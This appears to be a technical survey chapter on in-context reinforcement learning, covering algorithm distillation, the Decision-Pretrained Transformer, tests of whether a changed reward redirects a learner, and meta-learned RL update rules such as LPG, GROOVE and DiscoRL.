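The in-context reinforcement learners described so far were trained only to earn reward, so they had to find their own way of learning. Algorithm distillation instead trains a transformer to imitate an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, much as Klein and colleagues' models imitated existing search methods. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduced the method. If the transformer learns the algorithm itself, it should be able to learn wherever the original can.

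### Imitating a whole learning history

The method has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, separately on each of many tasks until it masters them. Save every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the last.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action in these records from the steps before it.
3. Put the transformer into a new task with an empty context. Each action it takes goes into the context along with the resulting reward, and the oldest steps drop out once the context is full. The weights stay fixed.

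The second step minimizes

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action that the source took at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to then.

The context has to span several episodes, or attempts at the task. The source's behavior hardly changes within one episode, so a transformer given only part of an episode can do little more than copy the current level of skill. Over several episodes the source improves, and the transformer can predict the next action well only by continuing that improvement. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length in a grid world, the first signs of learning appeared with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

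### The experiments

In all the test environments, an agent can find out what the task is only by trying things.

| Environment | Task | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Find the best of 10 arms in 100 pulls | Even-numbered arms paid best 95% of the time; in training, odd-numbered ones did | Nearly as good as the source |
| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal on a 9×9 grid, or 17×17 in a harder version | Position of the goal | Level with RL² |
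| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door, on a 9×9 grid | Mostly new pairs of positions | Level with RL² |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D space, using camera images | Position of the platform | Within 13% of RL² |

The source algorithm was UCB for the bandits, A3C for the two grid worlds, and a version of DQN for Watermaze. A3C trains one network on the experience of many copies of the agent. As a rough upper limit, Laskin and colleagues trained RL², the recurrent learner from Duan and colleagues, for a billion steps. RL² could practice in the environments during training, while the distilled transformer had only records.

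A second comparison, expert distillation, used the same transformer and context length but trained only on records of agents that had already mastered their tasks. It did not improve with experience in Dark Room or Watermaze, and sometimes got worse. Laskin and colleagues explain that its training data contained no exploration, which a new task requires. In Key-to-Door it improved slightly, because episodes there start in random places, some of them near the key.

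On the bandits, RL² learned well while the odd-numbered arms were usually the good ones, but it did worse than the distilled transformer once that changed. Symmetric learners avoid a fixed preference for certain arms by design. Algorithm distillation removes much of the incentive to learn one, because UCB doesn't favor odd-numbered arms and the transformer is trained only to predict UCB's actions.

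### Faster than the source

The distilled transformer needed much less experience on a new task than A3C or DQN, although A3C and DQN ended up slightly better. The transformer needed less experience partly because A3C ran 100 copies of the agent at once and recorded each one separately, even though each copy improved using the experience of all 100. The transformer imitates the record of a single copy, so it reproduces the improvement without the other 99.

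The gain did not depend on running several copies of A3C, however. Laskin and colleagues also ran A3C with a single copy on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. A transformer trained on these shortened records learned much faster than A3C.

This is useful in practice, but it is evidence against the transformer having learned A3C. A3C improves through many small gradient steps, and nine tenths of the experience behind those steps was missing from the records, so the transformer can't have been recomputing the updates. It must have learned how behavior in Key-to-Door tends to improve, which is knowledge about a family of tasks.

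### A simpler explanation

Some people in AI alignment first took the paper as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. Skeptics soon objected that the tasks were too similar to show this. In Dark Room, the tasks differ only in where the goal is, and once the context contains a reward, it also contains the position where the agent got it. A transformer could therefore do well with the simple rule of returning to where an earlier episode earned a reward and otherwise wandering around. It might add a few refinements, such as trying a different area after a failure.

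The same rule would explain why expert distillation failed. Every episode in its training records ended in success, so the transformer could not learn from them that a missing reward means it should look elsewhere. The skeptics said it would be strong evidence of a reasonably general learning algorithm if a transformer trained only on Dark Room learned in context to collect keys and unlock boxes.

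One reply was that Watermaze is a much richer environment, with camera images instead of coordinates. Images make it harder to recognize a place and walk to it, but the only unknown is still a fixed position. Another reply was that narrow tasks are a reasonable start, and that some distillation could be happening even if a simple rule explains the scores. A third was that sequence models are good at imitating many kinds of agents, so a crude imitation of a learning algorithm should not be surprising.

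The skeptics also argued that a context of a few episodes is enough when one success reveals the answer, but that in a large, highly random environment, an agent would need to combine evidence from far more episodes than the context can hold.

The simplest version of the rule, returning to where the last reward appeared, fails in Key-to-Door because it would take the agent to the door without the key. The transformer has to identify two places and visit them in the right order, and it can't just repeat an earlier sequence of moves because episodes start at random positions. But visiting the rewarded places in the order their rewards appeared would be enough, and this rule is also useless outside tasks of this kind.

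The transformer's ability to learn new tasks also depended on the number of training tasks. With 18 or fewer Key-to-Door tasks, it learned nothing on new ones. With 37 to 151 it learned a little, and the best results came with 1,212 and 2,424 of the 6,561 possible tasks. With 1,212 tasks, each of the 81 squares holds the key about 15 times on average and the door equally often. The test tasks were therefore mostly new pairings of key and door locations that had each appeared in training, which is step 1 on the transfer-distance scale.

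The bandit result is harder for skeptics to explain, since the transformer kept working when the arms that were usually best changed. But even-numbered arms were sometimes best in training too, so the test changed only how often each kind of task appeared. The simple rule "explore, then repeat what worked" is also a fair description of UCB. On bandits, that rule and a real learning algorithm are nearly the same, so the result can't show which one the transformer learned.

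### What a perfect imitator would learn

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a transformer would do if it minimized the distillation loss perfectly. Let $x$ be the context, $M$ a training task and $\phi$ the source algorithm. Then

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\sum_M P_\phi(M\mid x)\,P_\phi(a\mid x,M)$$

The transformer infers which training task it probably faces, then acts as the source algorithm would on that task. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling. It looks like task identification, but whether it is depends on what the context contains.

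If the context contains the source algorithm's full history, the source's next action depends only on $x$, because the source isn't given the task either. This makes $P_\phi(a\mid x,M)$ the same for every $M$, so the sum reduces to $\phi(a\mid x)$, the source algorithm itself. The bandit experiment comes closest to this case, because UCB chooses each arm from its short record of pulls.

If part of the history is missing, the source's behavior reflects experience that the transformer can't see, such as older episodes, skipped episodes or the experience of 99 other copies. The best prediction then uses knowledge of the training tasks to infer the missing experience. This was the case in all of the A3C experiments. The loss therefore favored a general algorithm on the bandits and something more specialized in the grid worlds, which fits the results on both sides of the dispute. But the formula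 only covers contexts that can arise in training, so even a perfect imitator of UCB could do anything in other contexts.

### Histories without a learning algorithm

If the transformer learns a reinforcement learning algorithm from its records, the records presumably need to contain one. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* by faking the learning. In the grid worlds, they wrote a program that is given the goal's location and walks there. They first replaced all its actions with random ones, then gradually lowered the share of random actions to zero. The resulting record looks like an agent getting better, although no agent learned from a reward.

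A transformer trained on these records still learned in context. In Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues trained it on 65 goals, and it learned to find the other 16. It also handled new tasks in Key-to-Door and Watermaze, where trained agents replaced the hand-written program.

The transformer could outperform its demonstrator. In another experiment, the demonstrator's actions stayed partly random to the end, so the best behavior in the Dark Room records earned 6.36 per episode, while the transformer reached 14.08. In Key-to-Door, the transformer earned 1.74 out of a possible 2, compared with the demonstrator's 1.0. This is probably because the demonstrator's correct moves always led toward the goal, while its mistakes were scattered in all directions. However, when the demonstrator rarely reached the door, the transformer also had trouble finding it.

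These results favor the skeptics. If the demonstrator knows the goal, $P_\phi(a\mid x,M)$ depends directly on the task, so a model can best predict the demonstrator's actions by inferring the goal from past rewards and heading there. Training on such demonstrations was enough to produce similar learning curves in the same environments. Good scores in Dark Room therefore can't show that a transformer has learned a learning algorithm.

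Harder tests suggest that real learning histories do contain something extra. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when training goals are scattered across a grid, a new goal always lies between familiar ones, so a transformer can reach it by interpolation. They placed most training goals near the center and most test goals near the edges. They also added 25 invisible obstacles to a 9×9 grid, and the agent had to learn to avoid them.

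In this grid world, a transformer trained on the histories of a real learning algorithm still improved with experience, but one trained on an optimal policy with added noise failed. Moeini and colleagues explain that noise produces random detours, whereas a real learner bumps into obstacles and then avoids them. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that a transformer trained to infer the demonstrator's goal has mostly seen goals near the center. A single comparison in one environment can't separate the two explanations.

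Distilling a real algorithm did not always work either. With simulated robots instead of the grid, the distilled learner earned more reward over time but did not reduce its collisions. On a four-legged robot that had to respect speed limits, its reward fell and its violations rose, even though the test limits lay within the training range. In the grid world, it also did worse with longer contexts, which counts against the hope that fuller histories would bring it closer to the algorithm it was distilled from. An agent that Moeini and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning, as in RL², did better throughout.

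### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which trains without learning histories. Each training example contains recorded steps from a task (possibly taken entirely at random), another state, and the best action in that state. The transformer learns to predict that action from the recorded steps and the state. On a new task, it starts with no recorded steps, samples each action from its predictions, and adds the resulting step to its context.

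The transformer explores even though nobody trains it to. While the context contains little information about the task, many actions could be the best one, so the transformer's predictions are spread out and it tries different actions. The predictions narrow as more evidence enters the context.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this amounts to standard posterior sampling. That method keeps a probability for every task it might be facing. Before each episode, it draws one task according to these probabilities and then acts as if that task were the real one. The proof assumes that the transformer fits its training distribution perfectly and that whoever collected the records had no private knowledge of the task. It also requires the transformer to see its earlier actions in the current episode, since otherwise it might head for one possible goal at one step and another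 at the next. In the grid-world experiments, the transformer did not see these earlier actions.

The theorem also shows how far the guarantee reaches. If no test task is more than $C$ times as likely in the test as it was in training, the expected loss compared with perfect play over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$C\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For a task that never occurs in training, no finite $C$ exists and the bound is empty.

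In practice the transformer did somewhat better than that. Lee and colleagues trained it on 80 of the 100 goals in a 10×10 Dark Room. A strict posterior sampler whose prior covered only those 80 goals would rule out the other 20, but the transformer found them about as well as the familiar ones. Given 100 random steps that had earned an average reward of 1.1, it went on to earn 61.5 per episode. Raventós and colleagues found the same in regression, where transformers trained on enough tasks stopped relying on the list of training tasks. Lee and colleagues also report that once the context includes a step onto the goal, the transformer walks straight there, as the simple rule predicts.

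Other tests require more than that rule. On bandits, the transformer matched UCB and Thompson sampling, and it still did well with noisier rewards and with all-or-nothing rewards, neither of which had appeared in training. In a version of Dark Room where the goal stayed in one corner, Lee and colleagues shuffled what the five actions did, so that "left" might move the agent up. The agent had to find out how to move, so remembering a rewarded place did not help. After 100 recorded steps, the transformer acted optimally on all 20 shufflings held out from training. So these transformers can learn more than where a goal is, at least when training includes other tasks that require it.

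Learned algorithms can also benefit from specializing to their training tasks. In some bandits, the arms' payouts all depend on the same two hidden numbers, so each pull gives information about every arm. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on records from Thompson sampling, which ignored this connection. The transformer learned to use the connection, clearly beat Thompson sampling, and nearly matched an algorithm that was given the structure from the start. It learned faster because it relied on a regularity in its training tasks, and that reliance could hurt it on bandits without the regularity.

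### Longer memory and changing tasks

Ma and colleagues address the skeptics' doubts about memory. Their method, recurrent algorithm distillation, keeps recent steps as they are and uses a second transformer to compress older ones into a fixed number of memory entries. To test it, they interrupted a bandit task halfway through with a stretch of random, unrewarded actions. They trained all the transformers with interruptions of 50 steps.

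An ordinary distilled transformer with a short context lost information from the first half of the task and had to explore again. One with a long context handled 50 steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. The version with compressed memory matched UCB at every length, which counts as transfer at step 2 (a wider parameter range). The comparison also shows that the long-context transformer had learned a procedure tied to the timing of its training records, although some of the longer tests may also have overflowed its context.

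The compressed memory also helped in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and several robot-arm tasks. All of these tests again varied only the positions of goals and objects, so they are stronger evidence about efficiency than about generality.

All the tests so far keep the task fixed while the agent learns. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of work on changing environments, argues that success on held-out tasks doesn't show whether an agent can recover when the task changes partway through, because old context can mislead it. If the goal in Dark Room moved, an agent that always returns to the last rewarded place would keep going to the wrong square until the old reward dropped out of its context. But failing such a test wouldn't prove that distillation had failed, because standard UCB gives old rewards the same weight as new ones, and even a perfect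 copy of it would adapt slowly to the change.

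## Can a new reward redirect an in-context learner?

An in-context reinforcement learner receives its goal through the reward. If it is retargetable, it should pursue a new goal when the reward changes and its weights stay fixed. Moving the goal square in Dark Room tests this only weakly, because the square moved in training too. Tests of retargeting differ in what they change:

- The goal is new but of a trained kind, such as another square to find. Most tests of algorithm distillation belong here.
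- The environment stays the same while the reward is reversed or recombined, so the agent should now avoid something it used to seek.
- The whole environment comes from a family absent from training, such as a different robot, and brings its own reward.

An agent can succeed in an unfamiliar environment without being redirected to a new goal. If green squares always gave reward in training and still do in the new environment, the agent can keep pursuing the same goal.

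Improvement with experience doesn't show that a new reward can redirect an agent either. The agent might be learning the layout of a maze while its goal stays fixed.

### Hearts and traps

Kirsch and colleagues tested how SymLA, their symmetric learner, and an ordinary recurrent learner responded to a reversed reward. The environment was a grid world with one heart and one trap, and the agent and both objects started each episode in random positions. Collecting the heart gave a reward of +1, collecting the trap gave -1, and nothing else affected the reward. The agent saw the grid as an image with separate layers of zeros and ones for its own position, the heart and the trap. Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained both learners with these rewards over lifetimes of 500 steps, each covering many episodes.

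In the original game, the recurrent learner went straight for the hearts throughout its lifetime, so it did well from the start and had nothing left to learn. SymLA began with rewards near zero and earned more as it gained experience.

Then the researchers swapped the two rewards. The recurrent learner kept collecting hearts, even though each one now lowered its score by a point. SymLA again started near zero and learned to collect the traps.

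Training gave the recurrent network no incentive to check which object gave the reward, as with bandits whose first arm nearly always gives more reward. This failure therefore doesn't show that a recurrent network can't learn from rewards. Swapping the rewards in half of the training lifetimes would have created that incentive, but the swapped game would then have been one of two familiar tasks, and the network could have solved it just by identifying the task.

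SymLA's success follows partly from its architecture. Exchanging the two rewards has the same effect as exchanging the heart and trap layers of the image. The order of the inputs makes no difference to SymLA on average, so it was bound to learn the swapped game just as well as the original. Its ability to learn the original game from rewards at all is more informative than its success on the swapped one.

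The guarantee covers only changes that amount to reordering the inputs. If both objects took away a point, no reordering would turn the game back into the training game, and SymLA might keep looking for an object that adds one.

Kirsch and colleagues expected that a truly general algorithm would match the recurrent learner on the original game, given enough steps. They didn't train a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on the swapped game, so it is hard to judge whether SymLA learned it quickly or slowly.

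### From one robot to another

In 2023, Kirsch and colleagues built general-purpose agents that had to adapt to a new reward and a new body at the same time. The agents are transformers trained on records of PPO's learning, much as in algorithm distillation. Kirsch and colleagues sped up the recorded learning by skipping some of PPO's policies. With a gap of three, for example, a record goes from the starting policy to the policy after three updates, then to the one after six. A transformer that continues such a record should improve about three times as fast as PPO.

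In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) used records from a single robot, the four-legged Ant. To create variety, they made many artificial tasks from these records. For each task, they multiplied all the observations by one random matrix and all the actions by another. The broad range of training environments therefore consisted of transformed versions of one environment.

The agents then learned in context on Reacher (a jointed arm that has to touch a target), CartPole and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They probably weren't good at these tasks from the start, because an agent with an unfamiliar body can't know in advance which output moves which joint. But in a 2023 presentation, Kirsch and colleagues labeled the results on new environments as early, so these results are better evidence that such transfer is possible than of how well it works.

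It is less clear how much the reward guided this learning. Ant and HalfCheetah both reward running forward, so an agent could do well on HalfCheetah by learning to run, whatever rewards it received. Reacher and CartPole are better evidence that the reward matters, because running doesn't help in either. One could test whether the agent uses the reward by rewarding it for running backward in HalfCheetah, where an agent that ignored rewards would still run forward.

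New robots usually have different numbers of sensors and joints, which a standard transformer can't accept. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses random projections to map observations and actions of any size to a fixed size. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii et al., 2023) addresses the related problem of action sets that differ from those in training.

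Changing the actions is a separate test from changing the reward. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the moves in Dark Room, their transformer had to find a new way to reach the goal, but the goal stayed in the same corner. An agent could pass every such test and still be unable to pursue a different goal.

### New task types with familiar goals

In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between task types in Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds. They distilled PPO's learning histories into a transformer and also had it predict, at each step, how much reward it would earn from then on. This prediction, the context value, becomes part of the transformer's context and is meant to keep a single unlucky episode from misleading the agent.

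They trained one agent on six task types and tested it on four others. All ten types use the same 7×7 format for observations.

| New task type | What the agent has to do | Related types in training |
|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossingS11N5 | Cross streams of lava to a green square | The same with fewer streams |
| FourRooms | Find a green square through gaps in the walls | Reaching a green square past walls |
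| DoorKey-6x6 and DoorKey-8x8 | Pick up a key, open a door, reach a green square | Opening a door with a key; reaching a green square |

Zhang and colleagues report that the agent improved from early to later episodes on the new types. It also adapted faster and earned more reward than three baselines: ordinary algorithm distillation, the version by Zisman and colleagues that uses noise to simulate learning, and the in-context decision transformer, a hierarchical method.

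So the agent did improve within its context, but probably not by learning a new goal. Zhang and colleagues explain that a failed attempt at a door or a bad route through the lava can inform later episodes. Both teach the agent how to reach the green square. The green square was also the goal in four of the six training types, so an agent that had learned in training to always head for green squares could do well on all four new types. The experiment is good evidence that the agent can handle new layouts and combine familiar subtasks, but it provides little evidence of whether a different reward would redirect the agent.

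On new layouts of the six familiar types, the agent often performed well almost from the start. On one of the wall-crossing types, its return averaged 0.945 over the whole test and was 0.949 in the last episode. The noise-based baseline improved much more on the key-and-door type, where its return averaged 0.042 but reached 0.552 in the last episode. Because a worse agent can improve more, test results need to include both the starting level and the improvement.

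The context value, a prediction the agent learned to make under the training rewards, could complicate retargeting. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero or froze it during a test, average returns fell on both task types they tried, so the agent's behavior depends on it. If a test reversed the rewards, the prediction might at first favor the old behavior.

### A transformer that can evaluate any reward

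He and colleagues studied a narrower problem, policy evaluation. This means predicting how much future reward each state leads to if the agent keeps following its current policy. They show that a transformer can do this in context by performing one update per layer:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=V_k(s)+\alpha\sum_j b_j\,\kappa(s_j,s),\qquad b_j=r_j+\gamma V_k(s_{j+1})-V_k(s_j)$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ after $k$ layers, and $s_j$ and $r_j$ are the states and rewards in the context. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The error $b_j$ measures how much a reward and the next state's value differ from what the transformer predicted, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The similarity

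$$\kappa(s_j,s)=\exp(s_j^\top s/\delta)$$

determines how much a correction at one state affects the estimates for others, and the temperature $\delta$ determines how sharply similarity falls off.

This construction accepts any reward function as input. The estimates start at zero and the rewards enter only through $b_j$, so flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of every estimate, and doubling the rewards doubles the estimates. The regression transformers that Naim and colleagues trained lacked this property.

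But He and colleagues built this rule by setting the attention weights by hand, and trained only the coefficients that scale each layer's update. Their work shows that a transformer with fixed weights can evaluate new rewards, but not that an outer loop would find such weights.

They tested the construction on five robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, a standard benchmark. They trained the coefficients on one task at a time and applied them to all five. Errors generally decreased on four tasks (Pick-Place, Pick-Place-Wall, Shelf-Place and Plate-Slide), whichever of these four supplied the training data, but coefficients trained on Pick-Place eventually made the estimates diverge on Plate-Slide.

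Transfer to and from the fifth task, Button-Press, failed. Button-Press had needed a temperature of 2.5, while the other four tasks all used 10. A temperature suited to smoothly varying values works poorly when values change abruptly between similar states, and this transformer can't adjust its temperature from the context.

He and colleagues generated all the movements by adding noise to near-optimal policies. They then measured how well the value estimates agreed with the rewards and with one another, mainly near the start of each episode. These results don't show a robot adapting its behavior. A full learner would also have to use such estimates to choose better actions.

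### Language models that receive only a score

People can use large language models as in-context reinforcement learners, although the models were not designed for this, by putting earlier answers and their scores into the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) did this without giving the model any written feedback. Each new prompt contained a description of the task, the model's earlier attempts, a number labeled "Reward" for each one, and an instruction on how to use them.

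One task was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. GPT-4.1 made up to 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. It also supplied its own rewards by rating from 0 to 3 how likely each step was to lead to 24. In the table, a problem counts as solved if any attempt solved it.

| Method | What the model receives from earlier attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
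| Independent attempts | Nothing | 49% |
| Self-Refine | Its own written criticism | 47% |
| Reflexion | Its own written reflections, based on the scores | 44% |
| Rewards, model decides when to explore | Attempts and scores | 84% |
| Rewards, fixed schedule for exploring | Attempts and scores | 90% |

This large gain came from experience within the context, since performance fell when the researchers set all the rewards to zero or kept only the last three attempts. The same method also beat the baselines by about 20% on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments in which the environment supplies the rewards. But with its reasoning mode on, the model Qwen3-32B solved fewer problems from a mathematics competition with rewards (80.0%) than with Self-Refine (83.3%).

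The experiments provide less evidence about retargeting because the prompt also instructed the model to reach 24, and the scores only indicated how close it was. Setting all the scores to zero isn't a neutral control either, since it marks every attempt as a failure. A more direct test would keep the instructions vague and give the highest reward for reaching 25. If the model's answers moved toward 25, the reward would have redirected it.

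Song and colleagues came closer to this when they asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. They scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. The model's score kept rising over 200 attempts, while the scores from independent attempts and Reflexion soon leveled off. Part of the gain could have come from writing longer abstracts, which tend to overlap more with any text.

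Classification with arbitrary labels is a cleaner test. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had language models choose labels and gave them only rewards, not the correct answers. Models with 500 million to 70 billion weights learned even with abstract labels. Such labels have no useful meaning, so the models had to learn from the rewards which label went with which kind of input. But the learning was unstable until the researchers changed the procedure, and the models were poor at reasoning from their mistakes.

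Exploration is often difficult in such problems. If a model settles on the first lever that gives a reward, it never learns whether another gives a larger one. Song and colleagues reviewed earlier bandit studies, including one from 2024 by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and wrote that language models often needed artificial interventions and still couldn't compete with standard algorithms. Many much stronger models have appeared since those studies.

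In the version of Song and colleagues' method that solved 90% of the problems, the prompt alternated between asking for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and asking for the best answer based on those with the highest rewards. The researchers thus chose when the model would explore, a choice that a complete reinforcement learning algorithm makes itself. GPT-4.1 did nearly as well when it made that choice, so the schedule helped on this task but wasn't essential.

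### How to test retargeting directly

A decisive test would keep the environment, observations, actions and starting weights the same and change only the reward. It would use several rewards that never occurred in meta-training, because a learner can handle a single reward reversal by exploiting symmetry or flipping a sign.

The heart-and-trap game could work for this with small changes. Suppose an episode ends at the first nonzero reward or when time runs out, and meta-training used only the first reward in the table.

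| Reward | Score of an agent that always collects the heart | Best possible score | Same as the training game with inputs reordered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart +1, trap −1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Heart −1, trap +1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Heart −1, trap −1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Heart −1, trap −1, one corner +1 | −1 | +1 | No |

To find out whether the reward caused a change in behavior, the experimenter could run the same agent twice in each game. In one run it receives the new reward $r$, and in the other it still receives the training reward $r_0$. The new reward determines the score in both runs:

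$$G(r)=R_r(\text{agent receives }r)-R_r(\text{agent receives }r_0)$$

An agent that ignores rewards has $G=0$, however much it has learned about the grid. When hearts subtract a point and traps add one, an agent that switches completely from hearts to traps has $G=2$. But an agent that stops collecting anything has $G=1$, so a positive $G$ isn't enough to show that the new reward redirected the agent. The agent's final score should also be clearly higher than that of an agent that does nothing or moves at random, and its scores should rise over the episodes.

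The last comparison is with a standard algorithm, such as PPO, that learns each new reward starting from random weights. Zhang and colleagues used a PPO agent trained directly on each test task as a reference for their six familiar task types, but they did not reverse the rewards.

If the in-context learner reaches a good score in 500 steps and PPO needs 50,000, meta-training has produced something that speeds up learning even for new goals. If both need about the same number of steps, the learner can adapt to the new reward but is no faster than an ordinary algorithm. If PPO eventually succeeds and the in-context learner never does, even with a context long enough to hold the same amount of experience, the new reward was learnable and the learned procedure is at fault.

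## Do discovered reinforcement learning rules work in new environments?

PPO is slow, but people can use it with almost any reward, because it is a rule for changing the weights of whatever network they give it. Several groups have tried to learn such a rule. An outer loop learns the update rule, and an inner loop keeps the rule's own weights fixed while using it to train a new agent from random weights by gradient descent.

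### Where the agent stores what it learns

An in-context learner such as RL² has to store everything it learns about a new task in its activations. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that on several simulated robot benchmarks RL² improves slightly at first and then hardly learns anything more. An agent trained by an update rule stores what it learns in its weights, so it can keep learning for millions of steps.

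The rule itself needs much less information. It can work from the rewards and the agent's outputs, and gradient descent then computes how to change each weight. A rule that never receives the observations can't encode which corner usually holds the goal. Every agent therefore starts from scratch and usually needs far more experience than an in-context learner does on a familiar task.

Gradient descent in the inner loop doesn't guarantee transfer. In one comparison the survey describes, RL² did much better on unfamiliar robot tasks than MAML, whose inner loop is ordinary gradient descent.

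### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced a meta-trained rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). In each state $s$, the agent outputs a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$, and a vector $y_\theta(s)$ of 30 numbers. In most hand-designed algorithms, the agent would predict its future reward instead of outputting this vector. LPG's designers did not specify what the 30 numbers should represent, so meta-training had to discover what was useful to predict.

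The agent acts for 20 steps, and LPG, a recurrent network, reads the record backward. For each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent had given to the action it took, and the lists $y$ for the current and next states. It puts out a number $\hat\pi$ and a target list $\hat y$, and the agent's weights change according to

$$\Delta\theta\propto\mathbb E\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

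The first term makes the action more likely in that state if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves the agent's list toward the target, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between them and $\alpha_y$ sets the term's weight. LPG receives the probability of the action the agent took but not which action it was, so the same rule can train agents with two actions or eighteen.

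Meta-training used 15 toy environments and about ten billion steps of experience in total. Ten of the environments were small grid worlds with objects to collect, and five were chains of states where the first choice determines a reward that arrives only at the end. The outer loop traced how the rule affected the agents' rewards over five updates at a time.

Oh and colleagues then used the finished rule, LPG, to train agents on 57 Atari games, and the agents outperformed humans on 14. If we classify tests by the agent's inputs and outputs, as with learned optimizers, this is step 4 transfer (a new family with different inputs and outputs). LPG did worse than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on Atari overall, but it beat A2C on a few Atari games and on most of the environments it was trained on. Agents outperformed humans on more games as the researchers added toy environments to LPG's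 training, and the chains with delayed rewards helped a lot.

The researchers still made some choices for the new domain. They chose the version of the rule and the agent's settings, including its learning rate, based on results from two of the Atari games, Breakout and Boxing. They also subtracted a baseline from $\hat\pi$, which helped slightly.

### GROOVE and the choice of training levels

The LPG experiments compared only three sets of toy environments, which differed in number and kind. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied number and kind separately. They trained LPG on randomly generated grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Transfer improved with the number of training levels, but training on five levels designed by hand worked better than training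 on 64 random ones.

Their method, GROOVE, looks for useful levels automatically. It scores a level $\phi$ by its "algorithmic regret":

$$\text{regret}(\phi)=V_\phi(\text{A2C})-V_\phi(\text{learned rule})$$

Here $V_\phi$ is the return that an agent earns on the level after training with the given algorithm. The regret is high when A2C can learn a level that the learned rule cannot yet handle. GROOVE stores up to 4,000 high-regret levels and mixes them with new random ones during meta-training.

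After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had a higher average score than LPG on 39 Atari games and a lower one on 17, with one tie. On four games from ProcGen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, GROOVE did better than LPG on two, worse on one and equally well on one. The researchers had chosen ProcGen games that A2C could learn. Both rules did worse on Atari than the best hand-designed algorithms.

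Measuring regret against perfect play instead of A2C gave worse transfer to MinAtar. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this measure selects artificially difficult levels, because it doesn't account for how long an algorithm needs to learn.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind greatly enlarged both the rule and its training environments. In their system, DiscoRL, the agent puts out a policy and two lists without assigned meanings, $y$ for each state and $z$ for each state and action. It also makes two predictions that the designers defined, one of which is the future reward from each action. The rule reads a stretch of experience and sets targets for the policy and both lists. In simplified form, the agent minimizes

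$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}+\sum_{u\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D(\hat u,u_\theta)\Big]$$

where $u$ stands in turn for the policy and each of the two lists, $\hat u$ is the target that the rule sets for it, and $D$ measures the distance between them. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ trains the two designed predictions. Unlike in LPG, $\hat\pi$ is now a full set of action probabilities.

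The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The second, Disco103, also trained on ProcGen and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The score is an average over the middle half of the results. It was higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules, but the agents were playing the games used in meta-training.

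The transfer results are more informative about generality. Disco57 beat the published methods in the comparison on ProcGen, which it had never trained on. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It also placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 challenge for the dungeon game NetHack, without rewards or subtasks tailored to the game.

Adding environments seems to have helped. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Its training included ProcGen, so that benchmark no longer tested transfer, but it did not include Crafter or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Disco103 reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero, a strong algorithm that plans ahead, on Sokoban. However, meta-training Disco103 took nearly twice as much computing (2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, against 1,024 for 64 hours), so the comparison doesn't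 isolate the effect of variety. Oh and colleagues report that performance rises with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with total experience.

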